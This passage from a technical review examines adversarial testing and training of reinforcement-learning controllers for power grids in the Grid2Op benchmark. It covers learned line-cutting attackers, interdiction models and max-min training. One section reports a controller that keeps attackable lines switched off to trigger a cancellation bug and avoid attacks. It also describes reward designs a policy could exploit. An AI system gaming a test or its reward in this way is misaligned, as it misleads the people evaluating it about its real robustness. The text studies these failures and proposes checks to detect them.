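One attack every 50 steps is nearly six times the rate of the 2020 competition, which had one per 288 steps. The random attacker strikes just as often but chooses its targets at random, so it gives a first estimate of how much of the damage came from frequent attacks alone. By this measure, training the attacker added little, since random attacks made KAIST lose 72% as many steps as the learned attacker did on the small grid and 97% as many on the larger one, and made PARL lose 89% as many.

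The measure is misleading for PARL, however. Under random attacks, PARL lasted 104 steps, enough for two or three attacks, while Pan and colleagues report that the learned attacker usually needed only one. At the competition's rate, two or three random attacks would take two or three days, most of the episode, but one well-chosen attack could still cause a blackout on the first day. The high attack frequency therefore makes random attacks look almost as dangerous as learned ones.

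The choice of line mattered less for KAIST on the larger grid. It survived only 55 steps under random attacks, so about one cut was usually enough to make it fail, whichever line the attack hit.

Omnes and colleagues' results support the view that attack frequency matters. With one attack a day, Baidu's entry scored 61.05 in their tests. Another entry from the spring competition, zenghsh3, dropped from 58.21 without an opponent to 19.10 with one, but still did better than taking no action. These tests used different scenarios and a different attack rule, so they can't measure the effect of frequency exactly.

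The length of the outages could matter as much as their frequency, but Pan and colleagues don't state how long a line stays out. If outages last four hours, as in the competition, at least one line is out for 48 of every 50 steps (96% of the time), compared with 17% under the competition's schedule. If they last longer than 50 steps, they overlap and the grid is soon in an N-2 state.

A cleaner experiment would run random and learned attackers at both frequencies, with the same lines, outage lengths and scenarios. The tester should retrain the attacker for each frequency, because the best line to cut may depend on how soon the next attack can follow.

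### Could any controller have survived?

If no controller could have prevented these blackouts, we would learn nothing about the controllers from the experiment. Van der Sar and colleagues warn that losing certain lines can leave a network almost entirely inoperable. Pan and colleagues excluded lines whose loss caused an immediate blackout, which deals with the most obvious cases. But losing one of the remaining lines can still cause a blackout ten minutes later that no controller could have prevented.

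There is good evidence that many of the attacks on KAIST were survivable. After Pan and colleagues retrained the controller against a learned attacker, it lasted 333 steps on average, long enough for at least six attacks, compared with 46 steps for the original. They ran no such test on PARL, so it could have lasted seven steps because the controller was poor, because its position was hopeless, or both.

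After a fatal attack, a tester can return to the saved state just after the cut and search for actions that keep the grid running. If there are none, the tester can go back an hour and search for preparation that would have worked. These searches distinguish controllers that responded badly from those that failed to prepare. If neither search succeeds, the attack belongs in the separate group for doubtful outages.

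The definition of the opponent needs checking too. *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Peter and Korkali, 2024) describes an opponent that attacks a 14-substation grid at every step by a fixed rule. As written, the rule disconnects every heavily loaded line at once or, if no line is heavily loaded, every line on the grid. No controller could survive the second case, yet the paper's controller did slightly better after five initial outages than after one. The program they ran must therefore have differed from the rule they describe, and a log of the lines cut would show how.

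### Attacker-defender optimisation

Power engineers had a way of finding the worst outage before anyone trained an attacker. They treat it as a game in which the attacker moves first and the operator responds as well as possible. If $x$ is the attacker's choice of up to $k$ lines and $y$ is the operator's response, the problem is

$$\max_{x \in X_k} \eta(x), \qquad \eta(x) = \min_{y \in Y(x)} D(x,y),$$

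where $D(x,y)$ is the demand that the operator has to disconnect and $Y(x)$ contains the responses that respect the limits of the damaged grid. Engineers call this N-k interdiction.

Cho, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) show in *Sparse Neural Approximations for Bilevel Adversarial Problems in Power Grids* that an exhaustive search is slow even for a single moment. On the 118-bus grid, choosing five lines from a list of 15 gives 3,003 combinations. Solving the operator's problem takes about 24 seconds for each, so finding the worst combination takes roughly 20 hours for one pattern of demand.

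As a shortcut, a neural network predicts $\eta(x)$ from the demand and the lines still in service. An optimisation program uses this prediction, together with simplified power-flow constraints, to search for the most damaging combination of outages. It then recalculates up to ten of the best candidates in full. For attacks on up to five lines, the search took 14.5 seconds on average. The attacks it found were on average 6.5% less damaging than the most damaging attack possible, and at most 19.2% less damaging.

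The prediction also performs worse on attacks unlike those in its training data. When Cho and colleagues extended the attack list to 31 lines but trained on only a tenth of the additional combinations, the average gap rose to 11.2% and the largest to 37.4%.

Other simplifications can also hide dangerous attacks. Many interdiction models, including the one in *Exact and Heuristic Approaches for the Stochastic N-k Interdiction in Power Grids* (2024), use the DC approximation. Some models replace the operator's problem with the mathematical conditions that an optimal response must satisfy. *Vulnerability Analysis of Power Systems* (2015) warns that this can exclude the most effective attack. For example, if an attack leaves the operator with no workable response, no response can satisfy the conditions, so the search excludes that attack. Cho and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing the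 operator to disconnect any amount of demand, but they leave out attacks that split the grid.

Interdiction models assume an ideal operator, while Pan and colleagues test a particular controller, including its mistakes. An interdiction model may therefore miss an outage that an ideal operator would handle easily but the controller handles badly. It is more useful for judging whether an outage is survivable, though it isn't conclusive. The operator in Cho and colleagues' model can't change the topology, so a controller that can might keep supplying customers whom the model has to disconnect. But the model also doesn't limit how fast generators can change their output, so a real controller may be unable to carry out the ideal response in time.

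Interdiction models can also help choose which lines to attack together. *Credible Interdiction for Transmission Systems* (Sundar, Misra and colleagues, 2019) limits the attacker to lines within a certain distance of a chosen point, or to lines that are connected to each other. These limits represent a storm or a physical attack in one area better than letting the attacker choose any lines on the grid, but there is no obvious reason to apply them to a cyberattack.

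### Newer learned attackers

Recent work trains attackers and defenders together. *Resilient Power System Operation with Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, 2025), a thesis from Hong Kong, describes a defender that sets generator output and an attacker that disconnects lines or generators. The attacker chooses from a list of all permitted combinations of outages, which becomes unwieldy for larger attacks. It sees the defender's decision before choosing, which puts it in a stronger position than the attacker in Pan and colleagues' experiment, which has to act before the controller responds.

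Wei's attacker is rewarded only for the harm that follows the outage, measured by unserved demand and broken limits. The defender's reward also includes the cost of normal operation, so the two rewards don't sum to zero, although Wei calls this a zero-sum game. This difference helps a tester because the attacker gains nothing by making normal operation more expensive.

*Real-Time Resilient Power System Operation with Defender-Attacker Soft Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 30- and 118-bus grids with up to three simultaneous losses. The defender left less demand unserved and broke fewer limits than conventional methods and other learned controllers. However, the results don't show how close the attacker came to the worst outage. Each attack follows a single generation decision, and a power-flow calculation then determines the damage, so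 the controller never has to reroute power during a series of attacks.

*ROAM* (2026) is closer to Pan and colleagues' method because it trains an attacker against a frozen defender, but that attacker falsifies measurements and does not attack power lines. Krame Kadurha and colleagues would like to see adaptive attackers in the L2RPN challenge. As a starting point, they suggest attacker-defender models extended over repeated control steps, in which the attacker tries to cut off as much supply as possible or raise operating costs.

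## Controllers that exploit the rules of the test

A controller can do well in a test by withstanding the opponent's attacks or by preventing them. In November 2026, Krame Kadurha and colleagues described a controller that prevents attacks, and they measured the effect. The controller, their entry in the AI4RealNet challenge, keeps certain lines switched off because this cancels most of the attacks.

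### Switching off a line to cancel attacks

When an attack is due in one of the challenge's three regions, the opponent there cancels it if any of the region's attackable lines is already out of service, for whatever reason. The team therefore keeps one attackable line in each region out of service, a policy they call preventive withholding.

The opponent drops a cancelled attack instead of postponing it. Its countdown stays expired, so it uses up another scheduled attack at every following step until a line comes back or no attacks are left. A region has about five attacks scheduled per week. If a line is out when the first one falls due and stays out for another 20 minutes, the whole schedule is usually gone, and the region faces no attacks for the rest of the week even if the line returns.

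This rule may be a programming slip. According to a comment in Grid2Op's current code, an attack is cancelled when "all attackable lines are disconnected", but the code tests `~status.all()`, which is true if any attackable line is disconnected. Writing `(~status).all()` would match the comment. Release 1.9.8 cancelled an attack only if every attackable line was disconnected, and otherwise chose among the lines still connected. Krame Kadurha and colleagues treat the current behaviour as a rule of the benchmark.

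They chose the withheld lines in advance. For each attackable line, they simulated a disconnection in a range of grid states and recorded the highest resulting loading anywhere on the grid. In each region, they picked the line for which the average of these highest loadings was lowest. They excluded lines whose removal would split the grid or turn another attackable line into a bridge.

During operation, the controller opens any withheld line that is still in service if the highest loading on the grid is at most 0.95. If an attackable line is the only one out in its region, the controller may reconnect it only when the highest loading exceeds 1.00.

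The controller simulates most of its actions before taking them, but not this line opening, so it may open a line when doing so is unsafe. In the three-line corridor at 270 MW, for example, the loading is well below the threshold, yet opening one line would overload the other two. The advance selection makes this unlikely but can't rule it out, because it relies on averages.

### What withholding achieved

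The team ran the controller with and without the opening of withheld lines on the same 764 scenarios, along with two simple reference controllers.

| Controller | Runs completed | Actual attacks | Attacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full controller | 706 | 62 | 0.1 |
| Without opening withheld lines | 679 | 2,378 | 3.1 |
| Do nothing | 152 | 1,226 | 1.6 |
| Only reconnect lines | 92 | 3,513 | 4.6 |

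Opening the lines prevented 97% of the attacks and raised the number of completed runs by 27. The controller completed 60 runs only with the part that opens the lines and 33 only without it ($p = 0.007$), so opening them probably caused some failures as well as preventing others. Krame Kadurha and colleagues stress that the attack counts measure exposure to attacks, not how well the controller withstands them. At least 644 of the 706 completed runs contained no attack.

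The second row doesn't show how the controller handles the full schedule either, because that version still follows the rule against reconnecting. After the opponent disconnects a line, the controller leaves it disconnected as long as loadings permit, which blocks further attacks in the region. It faced about one attack per region in each run, although the schedule contains about five.

Doing nothing has the same side effect, because a passive controller never reconnects the line it has lost. The simple rule that reconnects lines makes each region attackable again, and it completed fewer runs than doing nothing. In 2020, when the opponent could attack the remaining lines, a reconnection rule scored higher than doing nothing. The two grids differ, but a tester should check the opponent's code when an action as sensible as reconnecting a line does worse than doing nothing.

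The effect of withholding on the competition score is unknown because the team published no score without it. They did compare two sets of withheld lines, but the difference on the 208 validation scenarios was small enough to be noise.

They also warn that withholding a line removes redundancy, which an attacker free to choose another line could exploit. At 230 MW, the corridor with all three lines in service can lose one without an overload, so the controller doesn't need to respond. If the controller has already opened one, the other two run at 0.96 of their limits, and an attack on either puts the last line at 1.92 times its limit. The controller then has about 15 minutes to reconnect the withheld line.

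Krame Kadurha and colleagues programmed this policy by hand and described it openly. A learned policy that can switch lines might find the same trick by trial and error, since training rewards survival, and its developers might not notice. The trick would be visible in the logs as far fewer attacks than scheduled and long outages on attackable lines that neither attacks nor maintenance explain.

A controller can exploit its reward in a similar way. A Grid2Op teaching notebook (2020) describes a reward equal to the total spare capacity on all lines. All of a disconnected line's capacity counts as spare, so the best policy would be to disconnect every line. Ending the episode when customers lose supply prevents this, but the controller could still disconnect a few lines that the grid can do without.

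### Overfitting to an opponent

A controller can also overfit to its opponent without preventing any attacks, by learning responses that work only against that opponent's targets or timing.

The opponent usually attacks only a short list of lines. Entrants in the 2020 robustness track knew from CodaLab's page that the final test would use the same opponent, so they could prepare for attacks on its ten lines and ignore the rest. The lists may not change much between competitions. An example on Grid2Op's documentation page has 23 attackable lines, which include the ten from 2020 and, it appears, all six that Krame Kadurha and colleagues considered withholding in 2026.

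Their controller has other parts tied to particular lines, such as a prepared substation configuration for each of two lines that are especially dangerous to lose. Preparing for known weak points makes sense for a real operator too, but good results on those lines are not evidence about the others. Target lists also differ between studies, as Van der Sar and colleagues note about two they reviewed. They suggest repeating the experiments with a more balanced opponent.

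A controller can easily learn a fixed attack schedule. Peter and Korkali define an opponent that attacks whenever the step number is a multiple of a set interval, and the attacks in Pan and colleagues' experiment come every 50 steps. A controller could prepare the grid shortly before each attack and run it closer to its limits in between. It might not even need to know the step number, because a Grid2Op controller can observe how long an attacked line must stay out, which helps it work out when the attack began.

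Repeated use of a public leaderboard can also cause overfitting, as it appears to have done in 2020. During the 2026 validation phase, Krame Kadurha and colleagues ran 33 evaluations of 14 versions of their controller and used the results to decide which parts to keep. If 14 equally good versions each had an 89% chance of completing any of the 208 scenarios, the highest-scoring one would on average appear nearly four percentage points better than it was. The bias would be smaller if the versions tended to fail in the same scenarios. The chosen controller completed slightly more scenarios in the final test than in validation, so its completion rate shows no sign of this bias.

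Competitions limit this problem with a hidden final test. In the 2022 edition, the organisers ran each team's last valid submission only once on a private dataset (CodaLab, 2022). This can expose a controller tuned to the validation scenarios, but not one tuned to the opponent if the same opponent appears in both validation and the final test. Withholding worked in the hidden test of 2026 because the cancellation rule was still in force.

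### Five checks, from the cheapest to the most demanding

A tester should run these checks on the finished controller without training it further, using the same scenarios each time and changing one thing at a time. The tester also has to run each check on the do-nothing baseline.

Correcting the cancellation rule comes first because it takes a one-line edit, and because the other checks would show little if the opponent were still cancelling most of its attacks. With the condition from release 1.9.8, each regional opponent attacks one of the remaining lines when another is out. If a controller's completion rate then falls much more than that of a version without withholding, the original result came largely from the rule.

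Next, the tester can move the attacks to other lines by changing the list of line names in the opponent's settings. If the controller does worse, the cause may be that it is unfamiliar with attacks on the new lines, or that those lines are more dangerous to lose. As in the tests on held-out outages, the tester can compare it with a reference controller trained on the new lines to see how much of the drop is due to unfamiliarity.

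A tester can check whether a controller has learned the timing of the attacks by replacing the fixed intervals between them with random ones that have the same average. Some intervals will then be very short, which is harder for any controller, so the fairest comparison is with a controller trained on random timing.

The fourth check uses an attacker that was not used in training. Grid2Op includes two simple ones, and a controller cannot stop either by withholding a line. The random opponent is equally likely to attack any attackable line still in service, while the weighted opponent from 2020 favours lines that are busier than usual. An attacker trained on a different controller would be a harder test.

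The last check is to train new attackers against the finished controller. An attacker from an earlier stage exploits the weaknesses of the controller it was trained against, and further training may have fixed those and created others. The tester freezes the finished controller, trains several attackers against it from different random starting points, and takes the controller's lowest score as the result. Each new attacker gets at least as much training as the original one had.

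### Reading a table of controllers against attackers

These checks are clearest in a table with a row for each controller and a column for each attacker it is tested against. Pan and colleagues published one for the KAIST controller on the 36-substation grid, in which each row is a version trained against a different attacker. The figures are mean steps survived out of 864. They evaluated each trained version three times and kept the lowest result.

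| Attacker in training | No attack | Random | Random, favouring loaded lines | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Random, favouring loaded lines | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Learned | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

Each column compares controllers under the same attacker. In the third column, training against random attacks raised survival from 44 steps to 141. In the last column, the same trained version survived only 24 steps, compared with 46 for the untrained one. The standard errors are 8 and 10 steps, so the trained version may not be worse, but there is no sign of improvement. A tester who used only random attackers would have missed this.

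The lowest figure under attack in each row shows where that controller is weakest. It is 44 for the first version, 24 for the second, 39 for the third and 308 for the fourth. By this measure, only the fourth version's training, against the learned attacker, helped. Doing well against the training attacker but badly against the others would suggest overfitting. The fourth version doesn't show this pattern, since it also did far better than the other versions against both random attackers.

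In the last row, the controller survived 333 steps against the learned attacker and 308 against random attacks. The difference is within the margin of error, but an attacker trained to exploit this controller should do clearly more damage than random attacks. The learned attacker probably did no better because it was out of date. Pan and colleagues kept it fixed while they trained the controller, and apparently used it again for the test. The 333 steps therefore show that the controller learned to survive this attacker, and a newly trained attacker might well stop the controller sooner.

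A tester should add a column to the results table for that new attacker and one for each of the other checks. A row for a controller that takes no action shows how hard each test is. Each cell should give the number of attacks that actually occurred beside the survival figure, because 706 completed runs are weaker evidence of robustness with 62 attacks than with several thousand.

If the new attacker finds a weakness, the developers will want to train the controller on it. They then have to repeat the final check with a different attacker, because this one has become part of the training.

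## Training the controller against attacks

Once an attacker has found outages that a controller handles badly, developers can train the controller on them. In adversarial training, an opponent disconnects lines while the controller learns, so the controller earns a high reward only if it keeps the grid running despite the attacks. Researchers also use the term for training on falsified measurements while the grid itself stays intact, as in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026).

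### The max-min objective

Let $J(\theta,\theta')$ be the total reward that a controller with parameters $\theta$ can expect against an attacker with parameters $\theta'$. Pan and colleagues write the goal of adversarial training as

$$\max_\theta \min_{\theta'} J(\theta,\theta').$$

The inner minimum is a controller's result against the attacker that harms it most. The outer maximum selects the controller whose worst result is highest.

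An invented example shows why training can miss this goal. A controller can prepare the grid in three ways, and an attacker can cut line A or line B. The table gives the percentage of episodes survived.

| Preparation | Attack on A | Attack on B |
|---|---|---|
| For the loss of A | 100 | 20 |
| For the loss of B | 20 | 100 |
| Compromise | 70 | 70 |

The compromise is the max-min choice because its worst result is 70, compared with 20 for each of the other two. But it is never the best response to an attacker that always cuts the same line. If the attacker in training cuts only A, the controller learns to prepare for the loss of A. It survives every training episode but only 20% of episodes when an attacker switches to B.

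Retraining the attacker doesn't necessarily help. If the new attacker cuts line B, the controller learns to prepare for B. The next attacker then goes back to cutting line A, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely. Each round looks like progress because the controller's score rises from 20 to 100.

An attacker that chooses between the lines at random breaks the cycle. If it cuts each line half the time, the controller survives 60% of episodes on average with either specialised preparation and 70% with the compromise. The compromise remains the best response as long as the attacker cuts line A between 37.5% and 62.5% of the time.

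Omnes and colleagues define their ideal as a controller policy and an attacker policy that are best responses to each other. In the example, the only such pair is the compromise and an attacker that randomises within that range.

### Frozen and alternating attackers

Pan and colleagues trained an attacker once, froze its parameters at $\theta'_0$, and looked for the controller that maximises $J(\theta,\theta'_0)$. They had considered robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which trains the attacker and the controller in turn, but decided against it because it had converged slowly in other deep reinforcement learning experiments and had not made the controller more robust. Their procedure has five steps.

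1. Train the controller without attacks. The KAIST controller received 100 epochs, or rounds of training.
2. Freeze the controller and train an attacker against it.
3. Freeze the attacker and run the controller on the simulated grid. When an attack is due, the attacker observes the grid and cuts a line. The controller then observes the damaged grid and acts, and the simulator returns a reward.
4. From the recorded states, actions and rewards, estimate how $J$ changes with $\theta$, and adjust $\theta$ to increase it.
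5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for another 100 epochs.

Alternating training would then return to step 2 and train an attacker against the improved controller, as many times as the developers can afford.

Pan and colleagues report that training was difficult when the controller started from random parameters, and that starting from an already trained controller was extremely helpful. This is likely because an untrained controller soon fails to keep the grid running even without attacks, so it learns little from those failures about responding to attacks.

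Freezing the attacker makes the controller's task an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, but it also makes the result look too good. For any controller,

$$\min_{\theta'} J(\theta,\theta') \le J(\theta,\theta'_0),$$

so apart from sampling error, the score against the frozen attacker can only equal or overstate the worst case.

Some recent work, including that of Wei, Chan and colleagues, lets the attacker keep adapting. *ROAM* does so with falsified measurements.

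### Scores with and without an opponent

The first evidence for adversarial training on Grid2Op came from the 2020 competitions. Omnes and colleagues tested four entries and two simple baselines under the rules of both the spring competition, which had no opponent, and the robustness track, which had one. Three of the entries came from the robustness track, so their developers could train them against its opponent.

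| Controller | Developed for | Without opponent | With opponent | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rl_agnet (Baidu) | Robustness track | 71.21 | 61.05 | 14% |
| binbinchen (Huawei) | Robustness track | 63.97 | 52.42 | 18% |
| lujixiang | Robustness track | 73.73 | 45.00 | 39% |
| zenghsh3 | Spring competition | 58.21 | 19.10 | 67% |
| Reconnection rule | – | 25.75 | 10.76 | 58% |
| Do nothing | – | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |

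The three robustness entries did better than zenghsh3 under both sets of rules. They also lost a smaller share of their scores when the opponent was present, while zenghsh3 lost a slightly larger share than the untrained reconnection rule. These shares are only a rough guide because zero is defined separately for each column, as the result of doing nothing under those rules.

Omnes and colleagues caution that they could not draw a firm conclusion because they had only one strong entry from the spring competition. The entries also differ in more than their exposure to attacks. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues, 2023) describes the winner as using some hand-picked generator adjustments and a planning step that searches through the policy's proposed actions. Either could have helped during an outage.

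The entry lujixiang had the highest score without an opponent but came third with one. Omnes and colleagues attribute the high score to the entry's good management of energy losses, and note that it failed one scenario even without attacks. A developer who chose the entry with the highest score without an opponent would have picked the least robust of the three.

Training against the competition's opponent also gave little protection against a stronger one. Baidu's winning controller lasted an average of seven steps against Pan and colleagues' learned attacker.

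### Retraining the KAIST controller

Pan and colleagues' comparison is more controlled because they retrained the same controller, KAIST, against different attackers. The scores also show how retraining affected normal performance.

| Attacker in training | No attack | Random | Random, favouring loaded lines | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | −72.1 | −72.9 | −76.5 |
| Random | 42.2 | −60.2 | −51.4 | −85.7 |
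| Random, favouring loaded lines | 44.9 | −69.3 | −54.9 | −82.8 |
| Learned | 56.3 | −24.1 | −16.3 | −39.0 |

Training against the learned attacker raised the controller's score under that attacker from −76.5 to −39.0. Under random attacks, the same training gave a score of −24.1, compared with −60.2 for training on random attacks. Random attacks often hit lines whose loss does little harm, so much of the training on them would have been on easy cases.

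Training against random attacks was no defence against the learned attacker: the score was −85.7, compared with −76.5 without adversarial training.

In one example, the attacker cut the line between substations 9 and 10. The original controller let another line overload on the next step, the grid became unstable five steps later, and a blackout soon followed. The retrained controller spread the power over other lines and kept the grid running.

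Even so, the grid blacked out under the retrained controller after an average of 333 of 864 steps, or about 28 hours. The −39.0 is also an optimistic estimate of the controller's worst case, because Pan and colleagues did not retrain the attacker against the retrained controller and left alternating training for future work.

The undisturbed score rose from 41.2 to 56.3, and the controller completed all ten test episodes without a blackout. Extra training time alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because the two versions trained on random attacks with the same procedure scored only 42.2 and 44.9. Pan and colleagues also say the retrained controller lowered energy costs. The score can't confirm this, because avoiding blackouts would have raised it anyway.

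### When practice under attack lowers normal performance

Van der Sar and colleagues found the opposite effect on the 14-substation grid. They trained five PPO controllers with an opponent and five without, then tested both kinds under both conditions. The controllers acted only when a line reached 95% of its limit, or 99% in a further experiment. No controller completed an episode under attack, so the last column gives the percentage of steps survived.

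| Controller | Undisturbed episodes completed (%) | Undisturbed steps survived (%) | Steps survived under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.0 | 20.9 | 1.9 |
| Trained without attacks, 95% threshold | 78.6 | 87.3 | 4.7 |
| Trained with attacks, 95% threshold | 35.4 | 57.9 | 5.7 |
| Trained without attacks, 99% threshold | 92.6 | 97.1 | 4.8 |
| Trained with attacks, 99% threshold | 68.0 | 81.0 | 7.0 |
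| Greedy simulation, 95% threshold | 100.0 | 100.0 | 9.0 |

At the 95% threshold, training with attacks lowered survival on an undisturbed grid by 29 percentage points and raised survival under attack by one point. An episode on this grid lasts four weeks, so one percentage point is about seven hours. Raising the threshold to 99% helped the attack-trained controllers more than the others, increasing their survival by 23 points on an undisturbed grid and 1.3 points under attack. Developers should therefore tune such settings before concluding that training with attacks lowers undisturbed survival too much.

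The two kinds of controller also differed in other training settings. Those trained with attacks reused each batch of data 15 times instead of five and had an extra incentive to try varied actions. Some of the difference may come from these settings.

The attacks were probably too severe for the controller to learn much from them. Even the greedy program, which simulates every available action before choosing, survived only about two and a half days under attack. A learning controller that fails even sooner gets little practice on the rest of the month. Van der Sar and colleagues extended the training from 100,000 decisions to 500,000, but performance had already levelled off.

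On a much smaller grid, training under attack helped normal performance. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero, 2025) trained PPO controllers on five substations, with five runs for each design. It used 18 week-long scenarios for training and two for testing. It counted the training steps a controller needed before it could complete an undisturbed scenario without ever failing it again.

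In one test scenario, controllers trained without attacks needed between 0.77 and 1.91 million steps on average, depending on how they represented the grid, while those trained with attacks needed between 0.11 and 0.57 million. The averages for some designs exaggerate the difference. A mean of 1.6 million with a standard deviation of 2.47 million would result if four runs took about half a million steps each and a fifth failed to succeed within the limit of six million. In such cases, training with attacks mainly lowers the risk of a failed run.

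The controllers under attack earned lower rewards during training than the others, so the training curves alone would have suggested that the attacks were harmful.

Several differences could explain why the two studies disagree. The small grid leaves fewer responses to learn. Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues also limited training episodes to three days and started them at five different points in each scenario, so the controllers could practise on later days even after an early blackout. Pan and colleagues, who also saw normal performance improve, started with a controller that could already run the grid. Training with attacks seems to help when the controller survives long enough to learn from them and still meets a wide range of ordinary conditions.

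### A separate policy for emergencies

Responding to an outage and running a calm grid may call for different habits, so some developers train a policy for each. Peter and Korkali combine two PPO policies, both of which read the grid through a graph neural network. If any line's loading exceeds a threshold, the critical policy chooses the action:

$$a_t = \begin{cases}\pi_{\text{critical}}(s_t) & \text{if } \max_i \rho_i > \rho_{\text{threshold}},\\ \pi_{\text{general}}(s_t) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

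Below the threshold, the general policy stays active, but its reward discourages unnecessary changes. The critical policy has a larger neural network, with layers of 512 and 256 units instead of 256 and 128, and a higher learning rate. Peter and Korkali also tried giving the two policies different rewards, but this improved performance only slightly.

The controller was tested by N-k screening on the 14-substation grid, with demand 25% above normal and an opponent acting at every step. Each test removes a different set of $k$ of the 20 lines at the start, and survival is averaged over all such sets.

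| Lines lost at the start | Combinations | Survival with the controller | Survival without a controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 95.10 | 70.20 |
| 2 | 190 | 98.97 | 37.45 |
| 3 | 1,140 | 99.05 | 15.28 |
| 4 | 4,845 | 99.13 | 4.56 |
| 5 | 15,504 | 99.11 | 0.93 |

The gap is very large, but survival should fall as more lines are disconnected. On the standard 14-bus grid, a single line connects one of the generators, and losing that generator normally ends the episode. The line is out in one of the 20 single-line outages and in a quarter of the five-line combinations. If the controller could reconnect lines immediately, it could do equally well in all five tests, but a simple reconnection rule might then do well too.

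Such a rule would have been a useful baseline. A single policy with the same training would also have been useful, because comparing the controller with no controller doesn't show what the second policy adds. Using a dedicated policy is still a reasonable idea, since it would train only on stressed grids, but it needs to be tested against attacks that the controller cannot immediately undo.

### Staged training

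A developer can also raise the difficulty in stages, a method called curriculum training. Van der Sar and colleagues used three levels. At first, lines never tripped, however overloaded they were. After a fifth of the training, a line tripped if it stayed above twice its limit for 15 steps. Just before the halfway point, the normal protection settings returned.

Survival was high in the early stages but fell sharply when the normal settings returned. Training gives a controller little incentive to learn how quickly it must act if it has never lost a line to an overload. For controllers trained without attacks, undisturbed survival rose from 87.3% to 90.1% with the stages, which was not a significant difference. For those trained with attacks, undisturbed survival fell from 57.9% to 38.4%, and survival under attack stayed at 5.7%.

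The stages did reduce training time with an opponent from 87–124 minutes to 46–60. But they changed the protection settings, not the attacks, so the experiment did not test whether gradually increasing the number of attacks would work better.

Staged training can also switch between learning algorithms. *A cascading policy learning framework for enhancing power grid resilience* describes a controller for the 2020 robustness grid that trains first with PPO, then with TRPO, which limits each policy update more strictly, and finally with A2C, a simpler method. Each algorithm starts with the neural network the previous one produced. The controller trained on an easier version of the environment and was tested on the competition version.

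The full sequence survived at least 24 hours in 84 of 100 test scenarios. PPO alone never lasted that long, TRPO alone did in 2% of scenarios, and A2C alone did in 34%. The best sequence of two algorithms did so in 43%, and the best other order of all three did so in 63%. Training took about eight hours on one graphics processor, six of them for TRPO.

The ranking is uncertain, partly because the team trained each sequence only once, so a lucky start could explain part of the difference between two sequences. Some figures also conflict. The order PPO, A2C, TRPO has a success rate of 62% in one place and 42% in another, and two different orders have identical results in every column of a table.

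Surviving the first day is also a low pass mark, because the 2020 opponent attacks once in each 24-hour period, so a run that lasts a day has usually survived only one attack. Runs could last up to 2,000 steps, almost a week, but 95% ended by about step 1,957, so at most about 5% reached the end. Baidu's 2020 entry may have completed as many as 15 of its 24 week-long scenarios, a much larger share, although the test scenarios differ.

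In ten of the 16 failures, an attack on an important line came just before planned maintenance on a nearby parallel line. The controller could observe the maintenance schedule, so it had some warning of the second outage. In the other six, a substation lost all its connections. More training against single-line attacks would not necessarily help with either kind of failure. A developer could instead schedule training attacks close to planned maintenance.

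### Building robustness into actions and rewards

A controller can also learn robustness through its reward, without an opponent. The cascading controller's reward has four parts, and the one with the largest weight comes from simulating the loss of each line and checking the highest resulting loading. The controller therefore gets a higher reward for leaving a safety margin, even when there is no attack. This requires many extra power-flow calculations during training.

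Developers can also choose actions that work during outages. Huawei's binbinchen controller selects from 208 substation changes. Its developers found 62 of them by disconnecting important lines and searching for the best response, and the other 146 by running the same search without attacks. Lehna and colleagues added 300 actions that keep loadings low even if one more line fails.

Lehna and colleagues tested the controllers on the 24 scenarios of the robustness track with 30 random seeds. A rule-based version of binbinchen, which simulates its actions before choosing, had an average score of 38.44. The additional actions raised the score to 41.88, and returning substations to their original layout whenever loadings were low raised it to 48.90. A reinforcement-learning controller with the same actions scored 49.12, which is not significantly different ($p = 0.85$), although it chose its actions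 faster. They conclude that success depends heavily on having the right actions.

Limiting a controller to robust actions can, like adversarial training, improve its survival under attack but worsen it when undisturbed. When van der Sar and colleagues reduced the action set from 133 actions to nine robust ones, controllers trained with attacks survived 6.9% of steps under attack instead of 5.7%, but 41.9% of undisturbed steps instead of 57.9%.

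A learned controller can also fail after a change unrelated to attacks, such as a simulator update. Lehna and colleagues left the original trained version of binbinchen out of their comparison because it performed poorly with all 30 seeds on a newer release of Grid2Op. Developers should repeat the tests after every simulator update.

### What it costs

Training can be faster under attack. In experiments by van der Sar and colleagues, training for 100,000 decisions took 350–460 minutes without an opponent and 87–124 minutes with one. The controller decides only when a line is heavily loaded, which happens more often under attack, so less time goes into simulating the calm periods between decisions.

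Most of the extra training time goes to attackers. If an attacker takes as long to train as a controller, training one frozen attacker and retraining one controller for each of five random seeds takes ten runs. Five rounds of alternating training would take 50. The frozen method is a sensible first step, but a developer who stops there should leave time to train at least one new attacker to test the controller.

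Comparing only the final versions of the controller and attacker can hide instability. As in the example with lines A and B, a controller may become better against the newest attacker but worse against an earlier one. Saving every version of both lets developers detect this and return to an earlier controller.

### Choosing the attacker mix

None of these experiments compares different mixes of attackers, so a developer has to find the proportions by trial. A reasonable start is to divide the training episodes among three kinds:

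- episodes without attacks, so that the controller doesn't forget how to run an ordinary grid
- episodes with random outages across the whole attack list, since a learned attacker may concentrate on a few lines and leave the controller without practice on the others
- episodes with learned attackers, including earlier ones, to prevent the controller from going back and forth between weaknesses.

Pan and colleagues' results suggest giving learned attackers a large share of the training, because training against them also helped with random attacks, but training against random attacks did not help with learned ones. If resources allow only one learned attacker, it should be trained against a strong controller, since attackers trained against the weak D3QN controller transferred poorly.

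After each round, the developer can test the controller against every attacker on validation scenarios and give more episodes to the one that does the most damage. Each of the others should keep a minimum share of episodes. In the example, if an attacker mostly cuts A, this would push it back towards an even split, where the compromise is the best response.

Training should exclude attacks that cause a blackout whatever the controller does, because they take up time without showing which actions are better. The same applies to attacks that come too often for the grid to recover. It is safer to begin with a trained controller and occasional attacks, then increase the frequency to the level in the attack specification.

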